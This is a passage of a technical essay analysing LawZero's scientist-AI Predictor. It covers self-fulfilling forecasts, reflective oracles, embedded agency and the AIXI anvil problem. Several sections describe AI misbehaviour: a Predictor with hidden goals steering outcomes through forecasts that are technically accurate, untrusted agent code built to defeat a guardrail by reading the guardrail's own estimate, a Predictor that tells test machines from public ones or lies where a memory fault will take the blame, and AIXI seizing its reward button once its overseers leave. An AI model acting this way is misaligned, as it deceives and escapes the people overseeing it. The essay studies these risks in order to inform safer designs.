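The marker from the previous section, which steps right with whatever probability the system releases, illustrates the problem that invariance prevents. Every release between 25% and 75% comes true, so the Predictor could choose any value in that range and still be accurate.

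A Predictor with the goal of getting the marker to +5 could exploit this while giving only correct forecasts. It would answer 75% when the marker was to the left of +5 and 25% when it was to the right. The marker would drift towards +5 by an average of half a step per move, so from −3 it would arrive after 16 moves on average.

Invariance rules this out through the mirror symmetry between left and right. The relevant shuffle reverses every step and turns a released 75% into 25%. A Predictor unaffected by that shuffle has to satisfy

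$$b(-z) = -b(z), \qquad b(z) = Q(\text{right} \mid z) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $z$ is the marker's position and $b$ is how strongly the forecast pushes it to the right. If the Predictor pushes right at −3, it has to push left equally hard at +3. To steer towards +5, it would have to push right at both.

But a Predictor whose goal is to bring the marker to zero passes the test. It pushes right from −3 and left from +3, as the equation requires. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not protect against a target that mirroring leaves unchanged. A Predictor that drives the marker away from zero on both sides also satisfies the equation. It could be pursuing distance from the centre, and a user who feared extreme outcomes would not be reassured that it favours neither side.

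In a second version, the line becomes a ring, and a random offset moves the marker after the system goes into use. No position on the ring is special, so an invariant Predictor can't steer towards any particular one. This version is more robust because the shuffle only rearranges noise, whereas the mirror argument also needs the prior to treat a release of 75% and a release of 25% as equally likely.

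Few real questions resemble a ring. A bank's failure and its survival usually have different probabilities and different consequences, so swapping the two isn't a valid shuffle. A shuffle might pair the failure with another equally likely future, but the Predictor's limited query language has to be able to describe that future. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such pairings exist, but they don't analyse it. They expect pairings wherever the world has a symmetry that people can describe in words. That seems reasonable for coins and markers, but much less certain for elections, wars or the future of an AI company.

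### Modelling an effect without favouring it

LawZero's central claim is that a Predictor can model its effects on the world without favouring any of them. The shaky bank provides a way to test this. Two Predictors could both understand depositors, but one is honest and the other slanted. The honest one gives the bank a 10% chance of failure if the published forecast is below 30%, and a 90% chance otherwise. The slanted one differs only when the published forecast is below 30%, where it gives a 60% chance.

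With the honest Predictor, the scaffold finds two fixed points, 10% and 90%, and can publish 10%. With the slanted one, it finds only 90%. If it publishes 90%, depositors panic, and the bank probably fails as predicted. Nobody sees what a 10% forecast would have done, so the false answer can't be detected from later records. The guardrail might still withhold the 90% forecast if bank failures are among the named harms, but not if the Predictor also exaggerates the chance that the bank fails when the scaffold releases nothing.

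Consequence-invariance means that training does not reward the slanted Predictor for the failures it causes. Training even penalises it, because its 60% differs from the posterior's 10%. But that correction depends on training the network on questions about releases below 30%, and on the posterior being right about how depositors would react. A network could end up with the slanted answers by accident, and the scaffold would treat them exactly as it would treat answers chosen to make the bank fail.

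For accidents of this kind, Bengio and colleagues turn to probability. Their safety theorem bounds the chance that a network is dangerous at any step of training:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training contains no signal pointing towards harm. Nobody can directly compute either number. The argument is weakest for cases like the single bank, where a few wrong answers about one group of depositors are enough to cause serious harm.

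The separation between modelling and favouring therefore holds exactly for the ideal posterior, and it holds for the training signal if LawZero can meet its own requirement. For the trained network, the claim that it holds rests on a judgement about how likely certain accidents are, which experiments could partly check. Researchers could build toy banks with known reactions, train many Predictors on them, and count how often their errors remove the safer fixed point from the scaffold's list.

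Pressure towards harmful fixed points could also come from outside the training run. LawZero forbids anyone to select Predictors by how their released forecasts turned out. But suppose two companies sell scientist AIs and customers compare their track records. For banks that fail 95% of the time after a panic, a company that publishes the alarming fixed point has an average Brier penalty of 0.0475, while one that publishes the calm fixed point has 0.09. Lower penalties are better, so the company whose forecasts start bank runs will look like the better forecaster.

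## Predictors that must predict themselves

The road in the last section had no correct forecast because of how drivers happened to react to forecasts. A short computer program can be designed to cause the same problem for any predictor that is itself a program.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a predictor is a program $P$ that reads the text of any other program and returns the chance that it will print 1. Somebody then writes a program called Contrary, which does three things:

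1. It obtains a copy of its own text. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that a program can do this.
2. It runs $P$ on that text.
3. It prints 0 if $P$ returns 50% or more, and otherwise prints 1.

Contrary prints 0 if $P$ returns 90% and 1 if $P$ returns 10%. Contrary involves no chance, so the right answer was either 0% or 100%, and $P$ misses it by at least 50 percentage points. If $P$ never finishes, Contrary doesn't either, and $P$ makes no prediction. This argument, known as diagonalization, also shows that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

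The result still allows $P$ to be right about every program that doesn't consult it. Another predictor with more computing time can run Contrary and predict its output correctly, though a similar program can be written to make that predictor wrong. $P$ can even contain the correct rule that Contrary prints 0 after an answer of 90%, but Contrary will respond to any answer $P$ gives by printing the output that makes it wrong.

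Running $P$ would take a lot of computation if $P$ were a large neural network. But someone who reads a scientist AI's released answer can contradict it without running the AI.

Two predictors can also get stuck trying to predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs with access to each other's source code, and each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will stop, doesn't help, because players that can use the device are no longer ordinary programs, and it can't in general predict them.

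### Older limits, and the separate problem of size

Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that a calculating machine can't predict all of its own future, even in a deterministic world. It would need a description of its present state, but taking in the description changes that state and makes the description out of date. Popper assumed a physical machine that takes time to work and has to finish its prediction before the event.

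Thomas Breuer's *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) proves that a measuring apparatus can't distinguish all the states of a system that contains it. The main assumption is that the whole system has more possible states than the apparatus alone. The proof covers both classical and quantum physics, and it doesn't depend on how fast anything computes.

*Physical Limits of Inference* (David Wolpert, 2008) assumes even less. It defines an "inference device" as anything that people can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, and it doesn't restrict the device's computing power or the laws of physics. Every such device has something it can't infer, and the simplest example is the opposite of its own conclusion. If the question is whether the device will conclude "no", both possible answers are wrong. Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both infer each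 other's conclusions if every combination of their set-ups is possible. In that case, two companies can't both have a scientist AI that always correctly predicts the conclusions of the other's.

Breuer's result is closely related to the problem of size, which is easy to confuse with diagonalization. The problem of size is that no system can hold a full record of its own state plus everything else. Suppose a predictor has ten bits of memory and the rest of the world is a single coin. The predictor has 1,024 possible states and the whole world has 2,048, so some different states of the world must correspond to the same state of the predictor's memory.

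Size is often a manageable problem. A program can contain its own text, as Contrary does, and a short rule can replace a long record if the world is regular. A forecaster of bank failures can ignore nearly every atom in the bank, and more memory also helps. None of this helps against Contrary, which adds only a few lines to its copy of $P$, so a bigger predictor can be copied into a bigger Contrary in the same way.

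### An oracle that may toss a coin

Fallenstein and colleagues get around diagonalization by letting the predictor answer some questions at random. Their reflective oracle $O$ is an imaginary device that takes a program $M$ and a threshold $p$. The question it answers is roughly "Is the chance that $M$ prints 1 greater than $p$?" $M$ may itself query the same oracle, and may toss coins. For programs that are certain to finish and print 0 or 1, the rules are

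$$\Pr(M=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad \Pr(M=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0$$

where 1 means yes and 0 means no. If the chance is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with any odds. Each query gets a fresh random choice.

A revised version of Contrary queries the oracle on whether Contrary's own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then prints the opposite of the answer. The oracle can't always answer 1, because Contrary would then always print 0, making 0 the correct answer. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, Contrary also prints 1 half the time. Its chance of printing 1 is then exactly at the threshold, where the rules allow a random answer.

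Only even odds work. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $r$, Contrary prints 1 with probability $1-r$. Unless $1-r$ is one half, the rules require the oracle to give a definite answer, and Contrary makes either answer wrong by doing the opposite. If Contrary used a threshold of 30% instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 70%, so that Contrary printed 1 with probability 30%.

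That handles one program, but the oracle has to be consistent for all programs at once, including programs that query it about one another. The proof that such an oracle exists starts, roughly, with a table of the oracle's chance of answering 1 to each possible query. These chances determine how likely each program is to print 1, which in turn determines what the table should have contained. The corrected entry is 1 if the program's chance of printing 1 is above the query's threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is equal. A reflective oracle is a table that this correction can leave unchanged, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists.

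Contrary shows why the random answers matter. The corrected chance can be graphed against the oracle's chance of answering 1. The line stays at 1 until the oracle's chance reaches one half, then drops to 0. The forecast curve for the road had a similar gap and missed the diagonal. Here, every value from 0 to 1 is allowed at one half, so a vertical line fills the gap and crosses the diagonal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a crossing in cases like this, and Fallenstein and colleagues use a version that allows infinitely many entries.

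The method is limited for a scientist AI because randomness can make the oracle consistent without making any published forecast correct. Contrary receives only a random bit from the oracle, never the probability behind it. A scaffold publishes the probability itself, so a program that reads "50%" can react to that number.

There are also many reflective oracles. Consider a program called Copycat, which queries the oracle on whether Copycat will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints the answer. The oracle could always answer 1, always answer 0, or answer 1 half the time. All three are consistent, so Copycat's code doesn't determine which happens. Fallenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this for games. Players who use a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only their own strategy, and for every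 Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it. So the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts would here be built into the oracle, whereas LawZero gives it to the scaffold.

### Hypotheses that include the reasoner

A Bayesian reasoner must give some prior weight to how the world really works. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to meet when the world contains other reasoners like it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) illustrate this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever". The best response to any mixture of these strategies has the same form, so two such players can each include the other among their hypotheses. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which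 copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list. Adding that response changes what the other player should do, which may require another addition, and so on.

Leike and colleagues end this regress by taking as hypotheses all programs that can query a reflective oracle. A weighted mixture of those programs is also a program that can query the oracle, so it is one of its own hypotheses. A program with access to the oracle can also compute the best strategy against the mixture. A Bayesian player can therefore give some weight to a world that contains other Bayesian players as powerful as itself.

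No algorithm can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, Contrary would use it to calculate the probability of each oracle answer instead of querying the oracle. Contrary would then do the opposite of the likelier answer, and randomizing could no longer keep the oracle's answers correct.

Leike and colleagues find an algorithm that approaches an oracle in the limit. At stage $k$ it proposes answers to the first $k$ queries, rounded to multiples of $1/2^k$. It runs the programs involved for $k$ steps, checks whether the answers have broken a rule, and backtracks if they have. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, meaning that the answers converge but there is no way to tell when they are close. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", though they think it could lead to practical methods. They also show that players who don't know which game they are playing can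 still approach a Nash equilibrium if they explore enough. Wyeth and colleagues have since made the proofs more rigorous and extended reflective oracles to programs that print symbols other than 0 and 1.

Even a player with a grain of truth may never learn some things it needs to know. Leike and colleagues describe players whose priors make disaster the probable result of any departure from their current habits, so they never depart from them and never find out whether disaster would follow. A pure predictor has no such habits. But Leike and colleagues also point out that players typically don't learn to predict what would follow from moves nobody makes. A scientist AI has the same problem, because it has no records of the effects of forecasts it never published.

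### Learning about others from oneself

Meulemans and colleagues combine the reasoner and its surroundings in a single hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian agent treats its own actions as given and updates only on what it observes. Their embedded agent predicts both its next action and its next observation, and updates on both. If it acts more cautiously than it predicted, it also revises its beliefs about other systems that came from the same training.

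They prove in two ways that such an agent can have a consistent model of a world that includes it. One proof extends the work on reflective oracles. The other uses a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a weighted mixture of programs that can query the mixture's predictions. For example, a program can query whether the mixture gives the next bit more than a 30% chance of being 1. As with the reflective oracle, the answer may be random when the chance equals the threshold.

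At least one such inductor provably exists for every suitable prior. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 in any world that one of its programs describes. The proof does not establish whether there is only one inductor for a given prior.

Each construction has drawbacks. A program that never finishes leaves some probability unassigned, and a reflective oracle may split that probability arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1. The inductor leaves that probability out, but a program that uses the inductor must set a limit on its queries before it writes each bit, and all agents that share an inductor must start from the same prior.

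Self-knowledge improves predictions when systems resemble each other. Suppose a forecasting system might turn out to be cautious or bold, with equal probability, and so might a rival's system. Both started from the same base model, so there is a 90% chance that they are alike. The joint prior probability that both are cautious is 0.45. A reasoner that kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the rival would use 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Meulemans and colleagues measure the difference by

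$$\log_2 \frac{w(\text{self}, \text{other})}{w(\text{self})\,w(\text{other})} = \log_2 \frac{0.45}{0.25} \approx 0.85 \text{ bits}$$

where $w$ is the prior weight. Linking the two beliefs lowers the upper limit on total prediction loss by 0.85 bits if both systems are cautious. If one is cautious and the other bold, the joint prior is 0.05 and the limit rises by 2.3 bits. Averaged over all the cases, the link lowers it by about 0.53 bits.

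A lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower loss, and Meulemans and colleagues mention examples in which linked and separate beliefs lead to identical predictions. But they prove that linking never makes predictions worse on average under the linked prior. Whether linking helps in practice depends on whether the prior is roughly right about how similar the systems are.

LawZero's Predictor could benefit from this without any special sense of self. Records of how earlier Predictors answered are evidence about how a rival's system will answer, especially if both companies used similar data and methods.

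Meulemans and colleagues disagree with LawZero about interventions. They argue that treating an embedded agent's action as an intervention is artificial because nothing outside the world sets the action. They also argue that it is harmful in cases like the twin prisoner's dilemma. I think a scientist AI needs both conditioning and intervention. The Predictor should condition on what it knows about systems like itself when it predicts a rival's forecast. The scaffold should intervene, as LawZero proposes, when it compares possible releases.

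The agents in these theorems are also uncomputable, so no company could build them, and Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lose the grain of truth. The agents' predictions of one another are consistent because they all use the same oracle, which the paper calls a form of "precomputed consistency". Two companies that trained their Predictors separately would have no such shared oracle.

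### Questions about their own answers

LawZero builds its formal language in levels, so a statement can't use the formal name of its own released answer. But the lowest level contains ordinary English sentences, and English can refer to almost anything. The sentence "The answer released to this question is below one half" is an English version of the earlier statement that was true if and only if its released probability was below one half, so no released number is correct.

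Bengio and colleagues require a valid statement to describe a determinate property of the world. This sentence arguably meets that requirement, because it is definitely true or definitely false for each number the scaffold might release. It also fits within the probability model, because the ideal posterior can treat it as an ordinary variable that depends on the release. Its probability is then the chance that the release will be below one half. However, the scaffold cannot publish a correct number for it.

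Under LawZero's fallback rule, the scaffold could publish exactly 50%, the number with the smallest mismatch. The sentence would then be false, so the forecast would be wrong by 50 percentage points. It would be better to withhold the answer whenever the smallest mismatch exceeds some limit, such as 10 points.

LawZero could reject sentences containing phrases like "this question", but that wouldn't catch every sentence that refers to its own answer. For example, "The first answer that the system releases on Monday will be below one half" is harmless on Sunday, but refers to its own answer if it is the first question on Monday. To detect this, the scaffold would have to check what each sentence refers to when it arrives.

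Even a perfect filter for such sentences wouldn't be enough, because other AI systems can create the same loop from outside. Suppose a large trading program reads the released chance that a company's shares will fall on Friday. It buys heavily if the chance is 50% or more and sells heavily otherwise, and its trades are big enough to move the price. The question "Will the shares fall on Friday?" then raises the same problem as Contrary, but it doesn't mention a predictor, so only someone who knew about the market could spot the problem.

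The same trick could target a guardrail. Suppose an untrusted AI agent submits code for approval. The code looks up the guardrail's published estimate of the chance that the code will delete the company's files, and deletes them only if the estimate is below 1%. No published estimate is accurate, but the guardrail can work without one. The scaffold can query the Predictor for the chance that the files are deleted if the estimate is below 1% and the code runs. Deletion is almost certain in that case, so the scaffold should block the code.

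Conditional questions like this avoid the paradox as long as the other system reacts to the released number. They don't help if the trading firm runs its own copy of the network. The firm then reacts to what $Q$ computes, so changing or withholding the release makes no difference. The causal theories would need a variable for the computed number as well as the released one.

As with the earlier statement about one half, randomness in training could still make 50% a coherent probability under the ideal posterior, playing the same role as the reflective oracle's coin. But the firm can still look up the trained network's answer and know which way the shares will go.

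### How exact a self-model has to be

The system can often avoid predicting itself. If a user wants to know what the Predictor would answer to some other question, the scaffold can ask the Predictor that question and read the answer. This takes one extra query, and it works because the Predictor keeps no memory between questions. The method fails only when the answers to the questions depend on each other.

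A rough model is enough to predict the system's behaviour over many cases. Suppose the guardrail blocked 62 of the last 1,000 plans. If next month's plans are similar, it is reasonable to forecast that the guardrail will block about 6% of them. This forecast requires no knowledge of the network's weights.

The Predictor must predict its own published forecast more precisely when people react more strongly to it. In the reservoir example, each extra point in the published forecast lowered the chance of running dry by 0.6 points. If the Predictor predicts that the scaffold will publish 40% when it will publish 50%, it will estimate that chance at 56% instead of 50%, so a ten-point error about itself becomes a six-point error about the reservoir. On the road where each extra point lowered the chance of a jam by eight points, a five-point error about the published forecast becomes a 40-point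 error about the jam.

Exact self-prediction matters when the outcome flips at a precise number, as it does with Contrary and the trading program. In both cases, no published number can be correct, and the useful answer is conditional. For the trading program, the shares will probably rise if the published chance of a fall is at least 50%, and will probably fall if it is lower.

A rough self-model may be enough to forecast whether AI systems will do most AI research by the end of 2028. The system would influence the outcome through thousands of answers, and probably no single digit in any of them would decide it. That would change if a government passed a law that halted large training runs as soon as the system's published forecast reached 50%. The forecast could then depend on whether the scaffold published 49% or 50%.

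## What the model misses about its own hardware

Even a Predictor that forecasts its own published numbers well may have no model of the machine that produces them. The chips can overheat, the power can fail, and a fault can change an answer on its way to the user. The best-known argument about this kind of omission is the anvil problem for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent.

### An agent with no reason to avoid the anvil

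Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes AIXI as an extension of a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. AIXI works in three steps:

1. Its hypotheses are all the programs that take in its actions and print its next observation, which includes a reward. A program of $n$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$.
2. After each observation, AIXI discards every program that printed something else.
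3. It works out the expected reward of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon, then takes the first action of the best sequence.

All of AIXI's hypotheses are about what will arrive on its input channel, and none describes its observations coming to an end. Suppose somebody runs AIXI on an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power and gives it a robot arm and an anvil. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) draws on arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky to explain why AIXI might drop the anvil on the computer. If it had always been in a laboratory, it would probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it had noticed that grit on the camera lens spoils the picture, it might even expect a better view once the camera was gone.

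An obvious fix is to add programs that stop. Bensinger replies that for any program that stops when the anvil lands, a shorter one makes the same predictions up to that moment and then continues. If the instruction to stop takes $k$ extra bits, then

$$\frac{P(\text{stops})}{P(\text{continues})} = 2^{-k}$$

If one program is ten bits longer than the other, the odds of the longer one to the shorter one are 1 to 1,024. Both have predicted equally well so far, so experience can't change these odds until the anvil lands, when it is too late.

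Another fix is a scanner that reads the computer's transistors and feeds the results to AIXI. AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings, but it would still assume that its future actions follow from its present memories, whatever happens to the chips that store them. Punishing AIXI for going near anvils might work while its trainers were watching. But AIXI could notice that the punishments come from people pressing a button, and test what happens when those people leave.

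Some readers thought Bensinger underrated AIXI. A commenter, itaibn0, imagined it running on several machines in different places that share their data. AIXI could then learn what destruction does, because it would lose its senses and influence wherever somebody destroyed a machine. Another commenter, lmm, asked how expecting to lose contact with a city would lead AIXI to care about the loss. A system that only predicts doesn't need to care about it.

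### A world that computes the reasoner

Naturalized induction is the problem of defining good inductive reasoning for a reasoner that is part of the world and runs on its physics. Soares lists three open questions: which possible worlds the reasoner should consider, how to score its predictions, and how much prior weight each world should get. The first is hard because only worlds that contain the reasoner are candidates, and nobody has precisely defined what it means for a world to contain a given program. Wyeth and Hutter proved that a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations can miss simple patterns, so adding self-prediction isn't enough.

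Limiting the computation makes one part of the problem worse. Suppose a reasoner considers 1,000 programs and runs each for a million steps before every prediction. Each prediction then takes about a billion steps, so any world that contains the reasoner must run for longer than the million steps it allows each program. As Soares points out, the reasoner therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. LawZero's ideal posterior avoids this because its theories have no step limit.

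Bensinger proposes bridge hypotheses as a remedy. AIXI has a single fixed rule linking its hypotheses to its data, which is that it observes whatever the true program prints. A naturalized reasoner would consider many theories of the physical world, each with a rule linking physical states to the reasoner's data. One rule might be that a certain voltage in a certain chip is the "3" the reasoner has just received. The reasoner could then learn that a hot chip garbles its data and that a crushed chip delivers none.

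LawZero's causal theories describe a world that contains rivers, banks and data centres, so they avoid much of what Bensinger criticises. But the design is weak where the system's inputs and outputs connect it to that world. It has a fixed rule that every input record is true, and no rule for which physical machine computes the answer.

### A flood at the data centre

A Predictor has no robot arm and no goals that its destruction would frustrate. It can predict a flood at a data centre as well as any other flood, using river levels, the height of the building and the record of the pumps. It can also predict that a forecasting service in the building will go offline. But it may lack the information that the machines in that building are computing this prediction.

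Suppose LawZero runs the Predictor in two data centres, and a storm gives each a 20% chance of being under water at noon, independently of the other. At noon, a user asks whether the first one is flooded. Without the missing fact, the Predictor answers 20%. If the first data centre is computing the answer, the chance is close to zero, because a flooded machine couldn't have answered. If the Predictor knows only that it is running in one of the two, it should reason that the first is flooded only if the second is dry:

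$$P(\text{first flooded} \mid \text{answer computed}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 17\%$$

Knowing where the computation runs matters when the user asks about the machine's present condition, or when something that happens to the machine changes the answer. It would make little difference if the user had asked about a flood next week.

### Where the missing link makes answers wrong

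The formal design allows the released number to differ from the computed one but includes no theory of how often this happens. The earlier bank, for example, has a 3% chance of failing unless an alarming forecast raises it to 45%. $Q$ computes about 3%, which is 0000011111 in ten binary digits. If a memory fault flips the first digit, the scaffold releases 53% and depositors panic.

The Predictor can estimate the effect of releasing 53%, but the scaffold checks only the effect of the 3% it is set to release, do($\widetilde{Q}$ = 3%). This check ignores the hardware between the scaffold and the release. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a thief who has bet against the bank will replace the number with 53%, which would raise the bank's chance of failing to 45%. The bank's true chance of failing is then 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 45%, or about 3.4%, but the check still gives 3%. In Bengio and colleagues'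 notation, the signal that withholds an answer is also a binary digit of the release. If engineers stored it that way, a single flipped bit could release an answer that the guardrail had blocked.

Copies of the system can also fail together. Suppose three copies vote on each answer, and each copy is wrong on 1% of questions. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on about 0.03% of questions. If half of each copy's errors come from a flaw in their shared chip design, at least two are wrong on about 0.5% of questions, which is about 17 times as many. A Predictor could learn from maintenance records that such chips fail together, and still not apply this to the answer it is computing. Bensinger notes a similar gap in AIXI, which could meet its exact twin and learn nothing about itself from the twin's computations. The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe could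 learn about themselves from such a twin.

Computing an answer affects the world even if nobody releases it. Soares illustrates this with a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize easily, or do a very long calculation that opens the box and gets all ten. But the box contains a thermometer, and if the agent's computer gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes. No version of AIXI's set-up can represent this game, because the result depends on both how the agent thinks and what it does.

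A scientist AI could face the same problem without playing for prizes. LawZero's Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over many sampled explanations, which takes more computation. Suppose a user asks whether the crowded server room it runs in will pass 30°C within the hour. The chance might be 20% if the Predictor answers directly and 60% if it averages, because the extra computation heats the room. The guardrail wouldn't catch this, because it compares the harm from releasing an answer with the harm from releasing nothing, and the machine has already done the work in both cases. One answer rarely matters this much, but a popular service could noticeably raise demand for electricity and chips, and forecasts of that demand would need to include the service's own use.

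Forecasting how long the service will last is also difficult. A hospital might want to know whether it can rely on a scientist AI to check prescriptions for the next five years. The Predictor can represent its own service ending, which AIXI can't, and can estimate the chance from the history of similar services. But the evidence may be misleading. If the service is down 5% of the time and the dataset contains only the questions it answered, the records will show it working every time. To correct for this, the Predictor has to take into account that the machine it is assessing also produced the records.

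Often the scaffold could supply the link by adding a sentence to the question, such as "Machine 14 in the first data centre is computing this answer." That would fix the flood forecast, but it would also give the Predictor its location, which the designers have reasons to avoid. It also wouldn't help with faults that occur after the Predictor has finished. Engineers have ordinary remedies for those, such as error-correcting memory and an automatic check that the released number matches the computed one.

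### Records that the posterior cannot doubt

LawZero's formalism treats its inputs as rigidly as AIXI does. Each record has a selection variable, which represents what somebody recorded, and Bengio and colleagues assume that everything recorded is true. They also model the selection variables as causally exogenous, so nothing in the modelled world causes one statement to enter the dataset instead of another. These assumptions are hard to combine, because the dataset can contain a true record of a flood only if there was a flood.

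Real instruments violate both. Suppose a river floods on 1% of days. The flood knocks out the river gauge on 90% of those days, and the gauge fails on 1% of other days for unrelated reasons. Only about 0.1% of the days with a reading are flood days, so a system that treats the readings as a fair sample will underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. A missing reading is strong evidence of a flood, because it raises the probability from 1% to 48%. LawZero could recover this evidence by recording the missing reading as an event with its own causes, as in "the gauge sent no reading on 3 May".

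False readings are a bigger problem. Suppose water gets into a data centre's basement on one day in 10,000, and the water sensor always detects it but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of water is

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.001} \approx 9\%$$

If the data pipeline instead enters "there was water in the basement" as a direct measurement, the posterior assigns that statement a probability of 1. This raises the probability of possible causes of a flood that probably never happened.

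One false record can even rule out the correct theory. Two thermometers in the same room might read 21°C and 22°C in the same minute. If the pipeline enters both readings as facts about the room, any theory in which a room has one temperature at a time gives the dataset a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule eliminates all such theories, including the correct one. The outputs of executed computations also count as facts, so a faulty chip that records false arithmetic could have the same effect.

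Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that preparing the data may introduce rare errors. They recommend quality checks that flag suspicious observations, and more caution or abstention where safety is at stake. The checks help before a record enters the dataset, and the caution helps after the Predictor answers. But once a record is in the dataset, the ideal posterior treats it as certain, however strange it looks beside the others.

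LawZero could record instrument readings as reports, as it already does with people's statements. An entry would be "sensor 12 reported 21°C at 14:05", and the Predictor would infer the room's temperature from that report and everything else it knows, including how often such sensors fail. But Bengio and colleagues rely partly on direct measurements to teach the Predictor what a plain statement of fact means. If every measurement became a report, the Predictor would have to learn this from proofs, computations and its own inferences. As a compromise, LawZero could enter a measurement as a fact only when several independent instruments agree.

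### Two proposed repairs

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed space-time embedded intelligence in 2012. In their framework, the environment computes the agent, limits its memory and time, and can alter its code. The designers try to find the program that would do best when run in that world. Soares objects that this requires a probability distribution that already captures the designers' beliefs about the environment, so the framework offers little guidance on how a reasoner should learn what world it is in.

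The framework could compare programs for a scientist AI by all their physical effects, including heat. But consequence-invariance forbids choosing a Predictor by its effects, even its effect on the accuracy of its own forecasts. LawZero could more safely use the framework to choose the cooling system or the number of backup machines.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is more ambitious. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021, according to the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes hypotheses that each cover both the state of the physical world and the results of computations. A calculation called the bridge transform then works out, roughly speaking, which computations the universe is running. This addresses the definition that Soares found missing.

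A screen that shows a program's output illustrates the idea. If a different output would have changed the screen, that is evidence that something connected to the screen runs the program. To use this test, the reasoner has to leave open what the output is. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform breaks down and implies roughly that every program is always running. Infra-Bayesian reasoning avoids this by using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and planning for the worst case in the set.

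A predictor built this way could have a belief about whether the first data centre is computing its answer, and could then correct its flood forecast without anybody telling it where it is. It could also consider how many copies of itself are running and what they have in common. The main objection to the framework is that an agent of this kind can never count the running of an extra computation as bad, which conflicts with human preferences. This objection wouldn't apply to a pure predictor, because it has no preferences.

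The drawback is that a set of distributions can give a range, such as 5% to 20%, whereas LawZero's training target is a single number for each question. The framework is also a mathematical theory and not a training method, so LawZero couldn't simply add it to the existing design.

### The case for leaving the blind spot in place

The designers may not want to repair the output side. If training accidentally produced a Predictor with goals, knowledge of its hardware could help it pursue them. The Predictor could tell whether it was running on a test machine or a public one, or give a false answer when people were likely to blame a memory fault. Bensinger argues that agents like AIXI would be bad at improving themselves because they don't understand that changing their hardware would change their thinking. He therefore doesn't expect them to go through an intelligence explosion, in which an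 AI repeatedly makes itself smarter. One commenter on his post added that an AIXI foolish enough to destroy itself would only waste money.

However, an AI that doesn't understand its own hardware can still cause some kinds of harm. Bensinger also expects AIXI to learn that people control its rewards, and then to seize the reward button and neutralise anybody who might stop it. To do this, it needs to understand the button and the people, but not its own chips.

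A search process can also exploit hardware that it has no model of. Soares cites a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search found a circuit that used tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A neural network trained on a fixed dataset has far fewer ways to exploit its hardware than a physical circuit does, so the experiment is only a mild warning for LawZero.

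A stranger objection is that a predictor's ignorance could make it easier to manipulate. Solomonoff's method considers programs that simulate whole universes, some of which could contain intelligent agents. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how such agents might work out which data people feed to the predictor. They could make their universe output that data correctly until the predictor relies on it, then output false predictions.

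The agents can use the fact that somebody is feeding the data to a predictor, but the predictor can't. Suppose only one in 1,024 otherwise similar data streams ever reaches a predictor. With that clue, the agents' program needs ten fewer bits to pick out the right stream, which multiplies its weight by 1,024 relative to an honest theory. A naturalized predictor could use the same clue and remove the advantage. But it would be vulnerable to another attack, in which somebody simulates many copies of it so that it concludes it is probably in a simulation.

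LawZero's prior also favours short descriptions, so the objection could apply to its ideal posterior. Bengio and colleagues expect mechanisms that could sustain a difficult harmful plan to occupy only a small part of the space of theories. That is plausible, but the few that exist might still gain weight from a clue that the honest theories lack.

On balance, the scaffold is a better place than the Predictor to keep knowledge of the hardware. Its code can track which machine ran which query, compare copies that run on different chips, and withhold answers about a machine's own condition. This makes some answers less accurate but gives a hidden agent in the network less information to use. The argument doesn't apply to the instruments that supply the Predictor's data. Knowing that a river gauge fails in floods would give a hidden agent little help in finding out where it is, and without that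 knowledge the Predictor will underestimate the risk of floods everywhere.

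## Where the system ends: readers, tools and models trained on its answers

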